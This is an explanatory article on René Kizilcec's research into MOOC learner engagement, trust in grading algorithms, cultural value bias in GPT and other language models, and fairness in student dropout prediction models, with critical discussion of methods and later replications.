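# René Kizilcec on Cultural Bias in Language Models and AI in Education

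## Kizilcec's early research on online courses and trust in algorithms

René Kizilcec is an associate professor of information science at Cornell University who studies how algorithms and artificial intelligence (AI) serve different groups of people, mostly in education. Much of the debate on AI bias is about whether a system that performs well on average also performs well for women, ethnic minorities and people outside rich Western countries. Kizilcec and his co-authors have examined this question in particular systems by measuring the cultural values that GPT models express and the fairness of models that predict student outcomes. He came to this work through free online courses, where researchers could study very large numbers of learners from nearly every country, all using the same software.

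Kizilcec earned a first-class degree in philosophy and economics at University College London in 2011, then a master's in statistics (2015) and a doctorate in communication (2017) at Stanford University. After a year as an assistant research professor at Arizona State University, he joined Cornell in 2018, and he has been an associate professor there since 2024, according to Kizilcec's CV (2026). In 2025, two papers he co-authored won best-paper awards, one at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, and one at FAccT, a conference on algorithmic fairness. Nearly all his research is joint work, but he wrote his 2016 study of trust in a grading algorithm alone.

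A few terms come up throughout that research. Large language models (LLMs), such as the GPT models, are AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to produce and interpret language. Learning analytics uses data from courses, such as learners' video views and submitted assignments, to understand and improve learning. Dropout prediction uses student data to estimate who is likely to leave a course or college. A disaggregated evaluation reports a system's performance separately for each group or country instead of as one average. For example, a dropout model reported as 80% accurate overall could be right for 85% of the majority and only 60% of a minority that makes up a fifth of the class.

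### Four paths through an online course

Massive open online courses (MOOCs) are open to anyone and often have tens of thousands of learners. Soon after universities began offering them, critics focused on how few people finished. In *Deconstructing Disengagement*, Kizilcec, Piech and Schneider (2013) objected to dividing learners only into those who pass and those who don't. This counts someone who watches every lecture but skips the homework as a dropout, along with someone who opens one video and leaves, though the two have little in common. The three Stanford researchers wanted to derive a small set of patterns from the data, without deciding beforehand which ways of using a course were good.

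They studied three computer science courses, one each at high school, undergraduate and graduate level. They included only active learners, meaning people who did something on the course website after enrolling.

For each assessment period, which lasted about a week, the researchers gave every learner one of four labels and a corresponding number. Learners were "on track" (3) if they did the assessment on time, "behind" (2) if they handed it in late, "auditing" (1) if they skipped it but watched a video or did a quiz, and "out" (0) if they did nothing. To compare two learners, the researchers added up the absolute differences between their numbers for each period.

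Their example is a learner in the graduate course who hands in the first five assignments on time and the sixth late, then keeps watching videos but ignores the last three assignments. Her string is 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1. An idealised classmate who did everything on time has nine 3s, and the gaps between the two strings add up to 7. One who only watched videos has nine 1s, at a distance of 11, and one who did the first assignment and then left is 17 away. So she is closest to the learners who finish, even though she stopped handing in work with a third of the course left.

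The researchers sorted learners using k-means, a standard algorithm that divides cases into a fixed number of groups, placing each case in the group whose average it most resembles. Because k-means starts from random positions, they ran it a hundred times and kept the best-fitting result. They analyzed each of the three courses separately and found the same four groups in all of them. Completing learners attempted most of the assessments, whether or not they did well. Auditing learners followed most of the course by video and did few or no assessments. Disengaging learners started out like completing learners, but their participation dropped off, usually in the first third of the course. Sampling learners took part for only one or two periods, often to watch a single video.

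| Course level | Active learners | Completing | Auditing | Disengaging | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 46,096 | 27% | 6% | 28% | 39% |
| Undergraduate | 26,887 | 8% | 6% | 12% | 74% |
| Graduate | 21,108 | 5% | 9% | 6% | 80% |

The high school course's completion rate was five times the graduate course's. But among people who started out doing the assessments (the completing and disengaging groups together), about 51% later disengaged in the high school course, 60% in the undergraduate course and 55% in the graduate course. The three courses therefore retained these students about equally well. Most of the difference in completion comes from how many people were just looking around, so an instructor who rewrote the graduate course to raise its 5% completion rate would be working on the wrong problem.

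Completion rates also hide auditing. In the graduate course, auditors outnumbered completers, and in two of the three courses they rated their overall experience about as highly as completers did. These ratings may overstate auditors' satisfaction, because only 13% to 23% of them answered the end-of-course surveys, compared with 43% to 65% of completers, and those who answered were presumably the happier ones. Still, the ratings fit what some learners said of themselves. In Cetis' *Deconstructing my (dis)engagement with MOOCs part 2*, a blogger applied the 2013 labels to her own course record and added that not completing courses did not mean she had learned nothing.

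To test how robust the four groups were, Kizilcec and colleagues changed the set of labels in the undergraduate course and found that about 95% of learners stayed in the same group. They also computed a silhouette score, which measures how much closer learners are to their own group than to the others and has a maximum of 1. The average was 0.8. Such a high score is unsurprising, because learners who watched one video have nearly identical strings of zeros and make up most of two courses.

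The more serious limitation is that the study covered only three courses, all in computer science, and men made up 64% of active learners in one and 88% in the other two.

### From describing learners to predicting them

The 2013 method uses each learner's engagement record for the whole course, so it can only be applied once the course is over. Dropout prediction uses data from the first days or weeks to estimate how a learner will end up. It usually considers only two outcomes, finishing or not finishing, a split that Kizilcec, Piech and Schneider had criticized.

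Cunningham (2017), in a dissertation at Arizona State University, followed more than 4,600 people through a self-paced algebra MOOC. Using only the first day's work, the models predicted with nearly 80% accuracy who would complete the course. But only 4% completed it, so predicting that nobody would finish would have been right 96% of the time and helped nobody. It matters which learners a model gets wrong, and accuracy alone does not show this.

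In *Attrition and Achievement Gaps in Online Learning* (2015), Kizilcec and Halawa used the same kind of data to find out which groups were more likely to drop out. They examined how learners' demographics, location, intentions and prior experience related to their persistence and performance. Kizilcec said in 2017 that his earlier research had found differences by gender and education, but that the biggest gap was geographical. The 2013 data had already shown signs of this gap. In all three courses, the share of learners who only sampled the course was about 14 percentage points higher among those from India than among those from the United States, Britain and Russia, and the share who completed it was about 9 points lower.

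The evidence on gender is more mixed. *Females' Enrollment and Completion in Science, Technology, Engineering, and Mathematics* MOOCs (Jiang, Schenke and colleagues, 2016) found that women were less likely than men to enrol but equally likely to finish. The 2013 study also found that the ratio of men to women barely differed between the four groups within a course. Much of the loss of women therefore seems to happen before the first lecture, when a dropout model has no data.

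### Small exercises in different countries

In a January 2017 *Science* paper, Kizilcec and three co-authors tested whether brief psychological exercises for new learners could reduce dropout among groups that leave online courses more often. One was an affirmation exercise meant to counter learners' worry that people from their country do not belong in such a course. Stanford News (2017) reported that completion among learners in less-developed countries rose from 17% to 41%, enough to reverse the gap with richer countries. However, only 16% of the 2,286 learners in the first experiment, about 370 people, lived in less-developed countries.

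That spring Kizilcec and the Stanford psychologist Geoffrey Cohen published a second study, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), with 18,000 participants in two courses. Participants spent about eight minutes writing down two good outcomes of taking the course and two obstacles, then made "if-then" plans for getting past the obstacles, such as making coffee if they were too tired to study after work. The exercise had little effect across all participants. It raised completion in individualist cultures such as the United States by 32% in the first experiment and 15% in the second, but learners in collectivist cultures such as China and India did not benefit, as Stanford News reported in *An 8-minute exercise helps some online learners overcome obstacles* (2017).

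Kizilcec offered a cultural explanation, arguing that if-then planning suits people who see their circumstances as within their control. He also gave a simpler reason, that planning ahead will not help if "you're in a less-developed country and the internet is out" for days. The countries in the comparison differ in wealth and infrastructure as well as in individualism, and participants in collectivist cultures reported harder obstacles. The experiment randomly assigned the planning exercise but not participants' countries, so it cannot separate the effect of culture from the effects of these other differences.

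The gain in one subgroup could also be due to chance, which will occasionally produce such a gain alongside a null overall result if researchers divide the data in enough ways. The second experiment reduced this risk somewhat, and a much larger trial reduced it further.

Kizilcec, Reich and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling up behavioral science interventions in online education*, tested exercises of this kind over two and a half years in 247 courses from Harvard, MIT and Stanford, with about a quarter of a million students. They preregistered their hypotheses, putting them on public record before each wave of data came in. They expected medium to large effects but did not find them. Planning exercises raised activity in the first few weeks but did not change final completion rates. They report that moving from a handful of courses to hundreds can shrink the average effect by an order of magnitude.

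An exercise in which students wrote about how the course reflected their values still had an effect, though a smaller one than before. It raised completion in less-developed countries by almost 3%, according to Harvard Gazette's *Another disappointment for MOOCs* (2020), but only in courses where those students were already well behind. In some courses without such a gap, the effect was reversed. The researchers also tried to give each exercise only to the students it would help, using machine learning on the first year's data to assign exercises in the second. This did no better than assigning them at random or not at all.

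Other researchers have found similarly uneven results. Andor, Fels and colleagues (2018) ran four randomised trials of a planning prompt in MOOCs and found no effect on completion overall, but a 19% increase in one course. Wang, Wang and Gai (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions*, pooled 24 results on the technique behind the eight-minute exercise, most from outside MOOCs. They found a small to medium benefit, which was weaker when people worked from a document than when they worked with an experimenter. They warned that publication bias may have inflated the benefit.

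The quality of the plans may explain part of the variation in results. In *Which planning tactics predict online course completion?* (2024), Cho, Tao and colleagues, including Kizilcec, found that learners whose plans named a time of day were more likely to finish, but only a quarter of learners named one. This is a correlation, and organised people may simply be more likely both to write better plans and to finish. The evidence for the culture-specific effect reported in 2017 comes from two courses, and the large trial gives little reason to expect the effect in other courses.

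### How much explanation a grade needs

Kizilcec also used MOOCs to study trust. No instructor can mark thousands of essays, so learners mark one another's, and each grade is usually the average or median of the peers' marks. Some peers mark harshly or carelessly. Chris Piech, the co-author of the 2013 study, had worked with others on algorithms that corrected for this and made peer grades 30% more accurate. Most learners still believed they were getting a simple average, which raised the question of whether the course should tell them about the correction.

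In *How Much Information?* (2016), Kizilcec described an experiment on the MOOC platform Coursera that was based on an episode in a university class. Students in the class had discovered that some teaching assistants graded more harshly than others. They calmed down when the instructor promised a statistical correction, but became upset again when the instructor published the original and corrected grades side by side.

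The 103 learners in the analysis had each submitted an essay, graded it themselves and received an adjusted grade from their peers. Kizilcec randomly assigned them to one of three levels of explanation for the grade. At the low level, 39 learners read in one sentence that the grade came from their peers. At the medium level, 34 also read that a statistical procedure had adjusted the grade for the peers' bias and accuracy. At the high level, 30 read the medium-level explanation and saw the raw peer grades and how the adjustment had changed them.

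Learners answered four questions directly below their grade: how well they understood the grading, how fair it was, how accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6. He counted learners as disappointed if they had graded themselves more than two points above the grade they received.

| Explanation | Mean trust, grade lower than expected | Mean trust, grade about as expected |
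|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Medium | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| High | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Disappointed learners trusted the system much less than the others did when they were given little explanation. The gap disappeared when the procedure was explained, but came back when the raw grades were added. Kizilcec's interpretation draws on procedural justice theory, which holds that people can accept a bad outcome if they think the procedure was fair. In his view, explaining the procedure directs attention to its fairness, but adding raw grades directs it back to the disappointing result or just confuses people. Learners who saw the raw grades did report understanding the system less well than those who saw only the explanation of the procedure. Kizilcec found no effect of the explanation on trust among learners who got the grade they expected, since they had no reason to study it closely.

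A strength of the experiment is that it used actual grades that counted towards a certificate, where most earlier experiments had used laboratories or made-up shopping sites. But there were few people in each group. In the table, the gap in trust between satisfied and disappointed learners narrows by 1.18 points from the low to the medium level, because trust rose by 0.70 among disappointed learners and fell by 0.48 among satisfied ones. Kizilcec treats the fall as no change. With such small groups he may be right, but the rise is not much bigger, so it may also be due to chance. The test for whether the effect of explanation depended on disappointment gave p = 0.035, only slightly under the usual threshold of 0.05.

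The explanations also differed in more than the amount of information they gave. The medium text told learners that the procedure corrected for harsh graders, which is reassuring in itself. The high level added raw grades, and a different addition, such as a worked example, might not have reduced trust. Although learners saw a randomly chosen explanation, disappointment was not randomly assigned, and people who overrate their own essays may differ from their classmates in other ways. Kizilcec listed the small sample and the reliance on self-reports among the limitations and called for replication in other contexts.

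Later evidence does not consistently support a simple rule that a medium amount of explanation is best. In an online experiment on an algorithm for university admissions, 199 participants understood the algorithm better when they could explore it interactively or see its inner workings, but their trust did not change with the explanation or with how well they understood it. This might be because they had no grade of their own at stake. Williamson, Kizilcec and colleagues reported in *Algorithm Appreciation in Education* (2025) that educators prefer complex algorithms to simple ones. If so, complexity alone does not put people off, which makes the raw grades a more likely cause of the 2016 result than the difficulty of the statistics. However, educators choosing a tool are in a very different position from students receiving a mark.

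The 2016 study still reached a wide audience. WARC reported that Kartik Hosanagar and Vivian Jair of the University of Pennsylvania used it in the *Harvard Business Review* to discuss algorithmic transparency. An article excerpted by The Living Library concluded from it that users "will not trust black box models" but do not want very high transparency either, so companies should offer basic insight into what drives a decision and need not worry about how much source code to reveal. The claim about black box models does not match the data. Trust was highest in the experiment, at 4.18, among learners who got the grade they expected and had read only that it came from their peers, with no mention of an algorithm. The claim about high transparency overextends the study by applying a result about a grading correction, which a paragraph can describe accurately, to deep learning systems that nobody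 can yet describe that way.

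## The study of cultural values in GPT models and its later tests

Kizilcec's 2017 planning experiment compared learners from different cultures who used the same software. Once LLMs were in wide use, he and his co-authors began to measure the cultural values in the models' output. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), by Tao, Viberg, Ryan Baker and Kizilcec, compared five GPT models' answers to survey questions with those of people in 107 countries and territories. The final version was published in *PNAS Nexus* in September 2024.

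They were mainly concerned about writing. Someone who drafts emails with a model that leans towards trust and tolerance may come across as more trusting, or more supportive of gender equality, than they are. Colleagues may then think they are a poor fit for the organisation.

### Ten survey questions and a map

The benchmark is the Integrated Values Surveys, which combine the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. Tao and colleagues used the waves from 2005 to 2022, with 393,536 individual responses. Social scientists use ten of the questions to place countries on the Inglehart-Welzel map, a chart of cultural values.

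The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance of foreigners, gender equality and environmental protection. Its questions cover happiness, trust in others, signing petitions, homosexuality, and whether security or self-expression should take priority. The vertical axis runs from traditional values, which emphasise religion, family and authority, to secular values, which are associated with more acceptance of divorce, abortion and euthanasia. Its questions cover the importance of God, abortion, national pride, respect for authority, and whether children should learn obedience or independence.

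To turn ten answers into two coordinates, the researchers used principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the weighted sums of answers that capture as much as possible of the variation between respondents. They first put the answers on a common scale by subtracting the survey average and dividing by the standard deviation. Two weighted sums, after a rotation and a fixed rescaling, gave the coordinates x and y. A country's position is the average of its respondents' positions. The researchers put each model's answers through the same steps with the same weights, which gave the model a position on the same map. The cultural distance between a model and a country is the length of the straight line between them:

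distance = √((x of model − x of country)² + (y of model − y of country)²)

Each prompt began with a description of the respondent, such as "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question", followed by the question and an instruction to reply only with a score. Small changes of wording can change a model's answer, so the researchers tried ten descriptions, with phrases such as "typical person" and "world citizen", and averaged the ten positions. They tested GPT-3 with only one description because OpenAI withdrew the model before they could test the others. They set the temperature, which controls randomness in the output, to zero.

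All five models fell among the English-speaking and Protestant European countries on the map. GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland and 0.21 from Andorra, but 4.10 from Jordan and 4.00 from Libya. Calling these values American would be imprecise, because GPT-3.5-turbo was nearest to Sweden, GPT-4-turbo was nearest to the Netherlands, and only GPT-4 had English-speaking countries, Australia and New Zealand, among its closest matches.

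All the models leaned towards self-expression, but they differed on the vertical axis. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o gave more secular answers, GPT-4-turbo gave more traditional ones, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 were near the world average. The default answers did not get closer to those of the world's countries between 2020 and 2024. The mean distance was 2.39 for GPT-3, from 2020, and 2.42 for GPT-4o, from 2024.

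### Naming a country in the prompt

Tao and colleagues then tested cultural prompting, a remedy that any user can apply. They added a country to the description of the respondent, such as "born in Thailand and living in Thailand", and repeated the survey for all 107 countries.

| Model | Mean distance, no country named | Mean distance, country named | Countries that moved closer |
|---|---|---|---|
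| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

Cultural prompting improved the answers for 71–81% of countries in all five models. The abstract gives this range only for the three later models, which could suggest that the method began to work with GPT-4, but GPT-3 improved for more countries than GPT-4o did. The later models' answers did move further. Their mean distance fell by 35% to 39%, compared with 12% for GPT-3 and 16% for GPT-3.5-turbo. Mean distance is the better guide here because a count of countries doesn't reflect the size of each improvement.

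Results varied widely around the mean. Telling GPT-4o to answer as someone from a given country cut the distance between its answers and Jordan's values from 4.10 to 0.36, but raised the distance for Finland from 0.20 to 2.43. Finland's distance with this cultural prompting was therefore about the same as the average across countries without it.

Part of this is arithmetic, since almost any change will worsen the result for a country that starts 0.20 away, while one that starts 4.10 away has plenty of room to improve. But that does not explain why Finland ended up so far off, or why Taiwan, which started at an ordinary distance of 2.40, moved away to 3.94. Someone in Taiwan could not tell from the answers that the prompt had backfired, but developers can check them against the survey data, as Tao and colleagues encourage them to do.

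### What a short distance means

The two axes explain 39% of the variation in the ten answers, so a model and a country can share a point on the map and still differ considerably in their answers. Suppose a model accepts abortion more readily than a country's people do but also rates God as more important. These differences would offset each other on the vertical axis, and the model could land at the same point as the country. Long distances on the map are good evidence of disagreement, much better than short distances are of agreement.

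The country's point is also an average over people who disagree with one another. As in the 2017 planning experiment, country is used as a proxy for culture, so a devout farmer and a secular student in Jordan are represented by the same point. Averaging also creates a measurement problem. The trust question has two options, roughly that most people can be trusted or that one needs to be very careful. If 60% of a country chooses the first, the country's average lies between the two, but a model has to choose one, and its answer is scored like that of a country where everybody agrees. Even a model that always gave the majority's answer would miss the country's position. Some of the distance that remains after cultural prompting may come from this rather than from a misunderstanding of the culture.

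Tao and colleagues suggest that the skew may come from the English prompts, the training text or the values of a US-based development team, but the study does not establish the source. They also suspect that human feedback during training made GPT-3.5-turbo more secular. They call their explanation of the differences between models speculation because OpenAI has disclosed little about how it trained the later ones.

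Later work makes the developers' nationality a less likely cause. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, Luther and Brown (2025) compared six models with survey data from the United States and China. The two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were closer to the United States whether prompted in English or Chinese, even when told to answer as a Chinese person. In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and the Chinese model ERNIE 4.5 a set of psychological tasks and also found that a model's origin did not predict its cultural alignment. Training text and human feedback remain plausible causes, but neither study isolates them.

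### Option order, answer format and prompt language

A model's survey answers may also depend on the question's format. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models, including GPT-4o, 180 opinion questions for which they had human answers from 15 countries. They changed only the order of the options (for example, "very important" first or last) and whether the model replied with a number or with words. All five models' answers changed significantly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift was often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data.

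Using ten wordings in the GPT study does not resolve this objection, because they varied the description of the respondent but kept the same option order and reply format. On the happiness question, 1 means "very happy", so a model that tends to choose low numbers would look happier and score further towards self-expression. Averaging the ten wordings would not remove this error, because all of them would share it. The wordings do rule out the possibility that the result depends on one phrase, such as "average human being".

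Question format is less of a concern for the finding about cultural prompting. Tao and colleagues used the same format with and without a named country, so format alone cannot explain why GPT-4o's cultural distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36 when the prompt named that country.

Khan and colleagues also tested this kind of steering, but got much worse results. They told models to answer as people from each of the 15 countries and compared the answers question by question, without first reducing them to two coordinates. On average, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries' answers were from one another. An automatically optimised prompt reduced the ratio to 1.94. Even then, another country's answers were on average a better guide to a country's opinions than the model's. Cultural prompting may look much better on the map because errors can cancel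 out when answers are reduced to two coordinates, but not when 180 answers are compared separately.

Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers preregister such evaluations, as Kizilcec and his co-authors did for their 2020 trial of course exercises.

Sun and Wang (2025) make a related objection to a different study in *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*. According to MIT Sloan (2025), Lu, Song and Zhang had found that models consistently gave more interdependent answers when prompted in Chinese and more independent ones when prompted in English. Sun and Wang ran similar tasks with more questions on eight models instead of two, and found no overall effect of prompt language in any of their four main experiments. They call the original patterns "fragile artifacts of specific models and task design".

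Their replication was not exact, because the original authors had not released their test items. Sun and Wang also made the models give a reason for every answer. This could have affected the results, since Khan and colleagues had found that asking for reasons shifted models' ratings of job applicants' cover letters on three of six cultural dimensions.

The evidence on how much prompt language matters is mixed. If it has so little effect, it is less of a problem that Tao and colleagues asked everything in English. But in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, switching from English to Chinese brought the six models' combined answers 15.2% closer to China, while naming China in English prompts brought them 29.8% closer. Sun and Wang's objection is about language and gives no reason to doubt that naming a country changes the answers.

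### The same test on other models

*Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (Eren, Cook and colleagues, 2026) repeated the map procedure on five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. When the prompt named no country, all five clustered on the self-expression side of the map, as the GPT models had. Adding "You are a citizen of" and the country's name to the prompt reduced the mean distance for all five.

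The researchers also tried to improve the prompt automatically. A language model proposed new versions of the instruction, and a program scored each version by its mean distance from a set of training countries and kept the best. The researchers then measured the distance for countries outside that set. The last column below shows the most successful combination of optimiser and proposing model.

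| Model | No country named | Handwritten country prompt | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

This combination beat the handwritten prompt on four of the five models. But Eren and colleagues tried four combinations on each model, and only 8 of the 20 results were better than the handwritten prompt, one of them by less than 0.01. The optimiser also tuned the prompts on the same ten questions that measure success. Tests show that the prompts carry over to new countries, but it is still unknown whether they carry over to other questions.

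*The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) used a different questionnaire and found a less clear pattern. The questionnaire, by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, scores countries on six dimensions, such as individualism and long-term orientation. Luther and Brown compared eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1, with six countries. They measured the distance between a model and a country by adding up the differences on all six dimensions, so their distances run into the hundreds and cannot be compared with distances on the map.

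When the prompt named no country, five of the eight models were closest to the United States. This does not contradict the earlier match with Finland and the Netherlands, because France was the only other Western country in the comparison. Cultural prompting reduced the total distance for seven models. DeepSeek-V3.1's total fell from 1,037 to 792, while Llama 3.1 moved away from five of the six countries it was prompted to imitate. GPT-5 improved overall but came close only to the United States, to which it was already close without cultural prompting (a distance of 87 before and 83 after).

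In both studies, naming a rich European country could make the models' answers worse. This had happened with Finland, and it happened again when Luther and Brown told the models to answer as French people. The combined distance from France rose from 1,310 to 1,489, and every model ended up closer to the United States than to France.

The two questionnaires gave very different results for GPT-4. On the values map, its nearest countries were Australia, Iceland and New Zealand. On Hofstede's dimensions, it was closest to Iran and reasonably close to all six countries except the United States. The settings also differed, since Luther and Brown used the maximum temperature to get varied answers. Still, it is hard to maintain that GPT-4 has one cultural position. Khan and colleagues had found, for both people and models, that grouping countries by only a few cultural dimensions produced groups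 that bore little relation to those based on all six.

*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for different countries sat close together, near the middle of almost every dimension. This is another reason to be careful with a good score, because a country whose own values are near the middle will look well represented even if the model has no particular grasp of its culture.

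### Imagined surveys, dilemmas and essays

Tao and colleagues warned that a model's answers to questions such as how important God is on a scale from 1 to 10 might not predict what it does in ordinary use. Few users ask a chatbot such questions, and several later studies have tried other methods.

In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) asked models to imagine surveying people on a topic and to write out the replies. They then compared the share of replies in favour with the share in the actual surveys, which allows for disagreement within a country. They wrote the prompts in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese without naming a country, because users rarely state their nationality.

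Models with better language skills did not reliably show a better cultural fit. For Google's Gemma models, cultural fit improved with language ability in all four languages. For OpenAI's models, the relationship was positive in English (a coefficient of 0.11), negative in Dutch (−0.19) and not statistically significant in Danish or Portuguese. The best correlations with human opinion were only around 0.4. How consistently a model answered repeated questions predicted its cultural fit better than its language ability did, so part of what looks like cultural misalignment may be noise.

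*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) replaced the survey questions with dilemmas. For example, a model had to support or oppose a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones, instead of rating the importance of religion. The researchers recorded the probability the model gave to each option. They tested three small models on Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam.

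Here basic cultural prompting brought the model significantly closer to the country in only 1 of 12 cases, and Llama moved slightly away from India and Mexico. Another method added a detailed national profile to the prompt and also directly altered the model's internal activations. It did far better, reducing the distance between Qwen and India from 3.59 to 0.63. But the researchers had written the profile from the country's survey answers, and the intervention lowered scores on a general knowledge test, by up to 7.8 percentage points for Gemma.

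These models have 3 or 4 billion parameters and are far weaker than GPT-4o, so a larger model might be better at applying a named country's values to a dilemma. The dilemmas are also an imperfect measure. When 65 Vietnamese people answered both the survey questions and matching dilemmas, their survey answers were significantly related to their choices for only six of the ten questions, and for trust the correlation was negative. If people's stated values only partly predict their choices, a questionnaire is unlikely to establish how a model will behave.

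A conversation can also give a model cultural information without naming a country. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) describes an experiment that changed only details of a conversation such as the shopping site (Fnac for France, Flipkart for India). The more such cues the conversation contained, the more the models' answers differed between cultures on matters such as whether 6 p.m. is afternoon or evening.

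Kizilcec has also studied this question in longer writing. In *Large language models, social demography, and hegemony* (2024), Kizilcec, Alvero, Lee and others compared human and LLM-written text by the writers' social background. In another paper, with Lee, Alvero and Joachims, he used college admission essays and reported poor alignment and steerability. Essays reflect social differences that a single point for each country cannot represent, and they are much closer to what people ask a model to write.

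## Fairness in models that predict student outcomes

Besides studying what GPT models write, Kizilcec and his co-authors have studied models that predict how well students will do, where an error can leave a struggling student without help. In *Algorithmic Fairness in Education*, Kizilcec and Lee (2020) explain how such models can disadvantage some groups even when nobody intends it. They divide the process into measurement (collecting the data), model learning (finding patterns in the data) and action (using the predictions).

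Measurement can introduce bias if an admissions model counts grades in Advanced Placement courses, which are college-level classes in US high schools. This puts applicants at a disadvantage if their schools don't offer these classes, and such schools are more common in poor districts. In model learning, a dropout model trained mostly on men's records may work less well for women. Evaluating the model separately for men and women would reveal this, and developers can partly correct for it by giving women's records more weight. At the action step, an admissions officer who distrusts a model may overrule it only when it contradicts her stereotypes, which is one reason Kizilcec's earlier research on trust in algorithms is relevant.

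Most formal measures of fairness cover only the model-learning step, because right and wrong predictions are easy to count there. A model can pass all of them and still do harm if the data measured the wrong thing or if staff treat flagged students badly.

### What counts as a fair prediction

Statistical definitions of fairness compare groups. Let D = 1 mean that the model flags a student as likely to drop out, Y = 1 that the student does drop out, and G the student's group, a or b. Kizilcec and Lee describe three criteria:

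- Independence: P(D = 1 | G = a) = P(D = 1 | G = b). The model flags the same share of each group.
- Separation: P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = b), and likewise for Y = 0. The model catches the same share of each group's dropouts and wrongly flags the same share of those who stay.
- Sufficiency: P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = b). A flag is equally likely to be right in each group.

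Equal accuracy guarantees none of these. In the following invented example, a model makes predictions for two groups of 100 students.

| Invented example | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Students who drop out | 40 | 20 |
| Dropouts the model flags | 32 | 8 |
| Dropouts the model misses | 8 | 12 |
| Stayers the model wrongly flags | 12 | 8 |
| Correct predictions | 80 | 80 |

The model is 80% accurate for both groups, but it misses 20% of the dropouts in group A and 60% of those in group B. If advisers call the students it flags, most of the students in group B who need a call will not get one.

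The developer could lower the risk score at which the model flags students in group B. If the model then flagged 16 of the group's 20 dropouts (80%) and 16 of its 80 stayers (20%), it would match the rates in group A and satisfy separation. But 32 of the 44 flagged students in group A would drop out (73%), compared with 16 of the 32 in group B (50%), which violates sufficiency. The model would also flag 44% of group A and 32% of group B, which violates independence.

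More tuning will not remove the conflict. If a model catches a share r of a group's dropouts and wrongly flags a share f of its stayers, and a share p of the group drops out, then the share of flags that are right is

r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

Separation requires a model to flag the same share of students who drop out in both groups, and the same share of students who stay. If the groups have different dropout rates, the share of flagged students who drop out must then differ between them, unless the model flags no students who drop out or no students who stay. Outside those cases, a university whose groups drop out at different rates has to choose between separation and making its flags equally accurate for both groups.

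Kizilcec and Lee argue that the choice of fairness criterion depends on what the university does with the predictions. Separation and sufficiency suit a model that allocates extra help, because the aim is to find the students who are at risk, but neither is enough alone. For example, if 25% of men and 50% of women drop out, a model could flag every man and a small group of women of whom 25% drop out. The model would satisfy sufficiency, because the same share of flagged men and flagged women drop out, but it would miss nearly all the women at risk.

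Using a lower threshold for group B alone also conflicts with similarity-based fairness, which requires similar predictions for similar students. Somebody has to decide what makes two students similar, and that decision can itself be unfair. A simpler approach is to leave out protected attributes, such as gender or race, on which discrimination is legally or ethically restricted. However, a model may be able to infer them from other data. Causal definitions of fairness require that a student would get the same prediction if she belonged to another group. This is hard to check because a university has no data on what a woman's records would look like if she were a man.

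### Dropout models with and without protected attributes

In *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?* (2021), Yu, Lee and Kizilcec tested the effect of leaving protected attributes out of these models. They used records of 93,457 on-campus students and 24,198 students in fully online degrees at a large US public university that accepts 86% of applicants. They counted students who did not return the following autumn as dropouts.

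One version of the model used 58 features, including high-school grades, course load and first-term results. The other left out four of them: gender, high financial need, whether students were the first in their family to attend college, and whether they belonged to an underrepresented minority (here, anyone not Asian or White). The researchers trained both versions on earlier cohorts and tested them on students who entered in autumn 2018, as a university would have to do. The table shows the results for gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees and did slightly better than logistic regression.

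| Measure | Online, with attributes | Online, without | On campus, with attributes | On campus, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.8% | 75.6% | 83.9% | 83.9% |
| Dropouts the model caught | 67.3% | 67.1% | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Stayers it left unflagged | 82.4% | 82.3% | 89.1% | 89.1% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The main reason seems to be that the four attributes, even combined, explained almost none of the variation in dropout. The other features also partly revealed students' gender, though not the other three attributes.

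For on-campus students in the 2018 test cohort, the model was slightly less accurate than predicting that everybody stays. Yu and colleagues compare the model with an accuracy of 83.1% for that prediction, but 15.6% of men and 14.0% of women in the cohort dropped out, so it would have been right for at least 84.4% of students. The model is still more useful, because it found about half of the students who left.

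The researchers measured fairness by comparing accuracy and the two error rates between groups. On campus, both versions performed unequally across all four attributes, especially in the share of dropouts they identified. Including the attributes did not significantly change these gaps.

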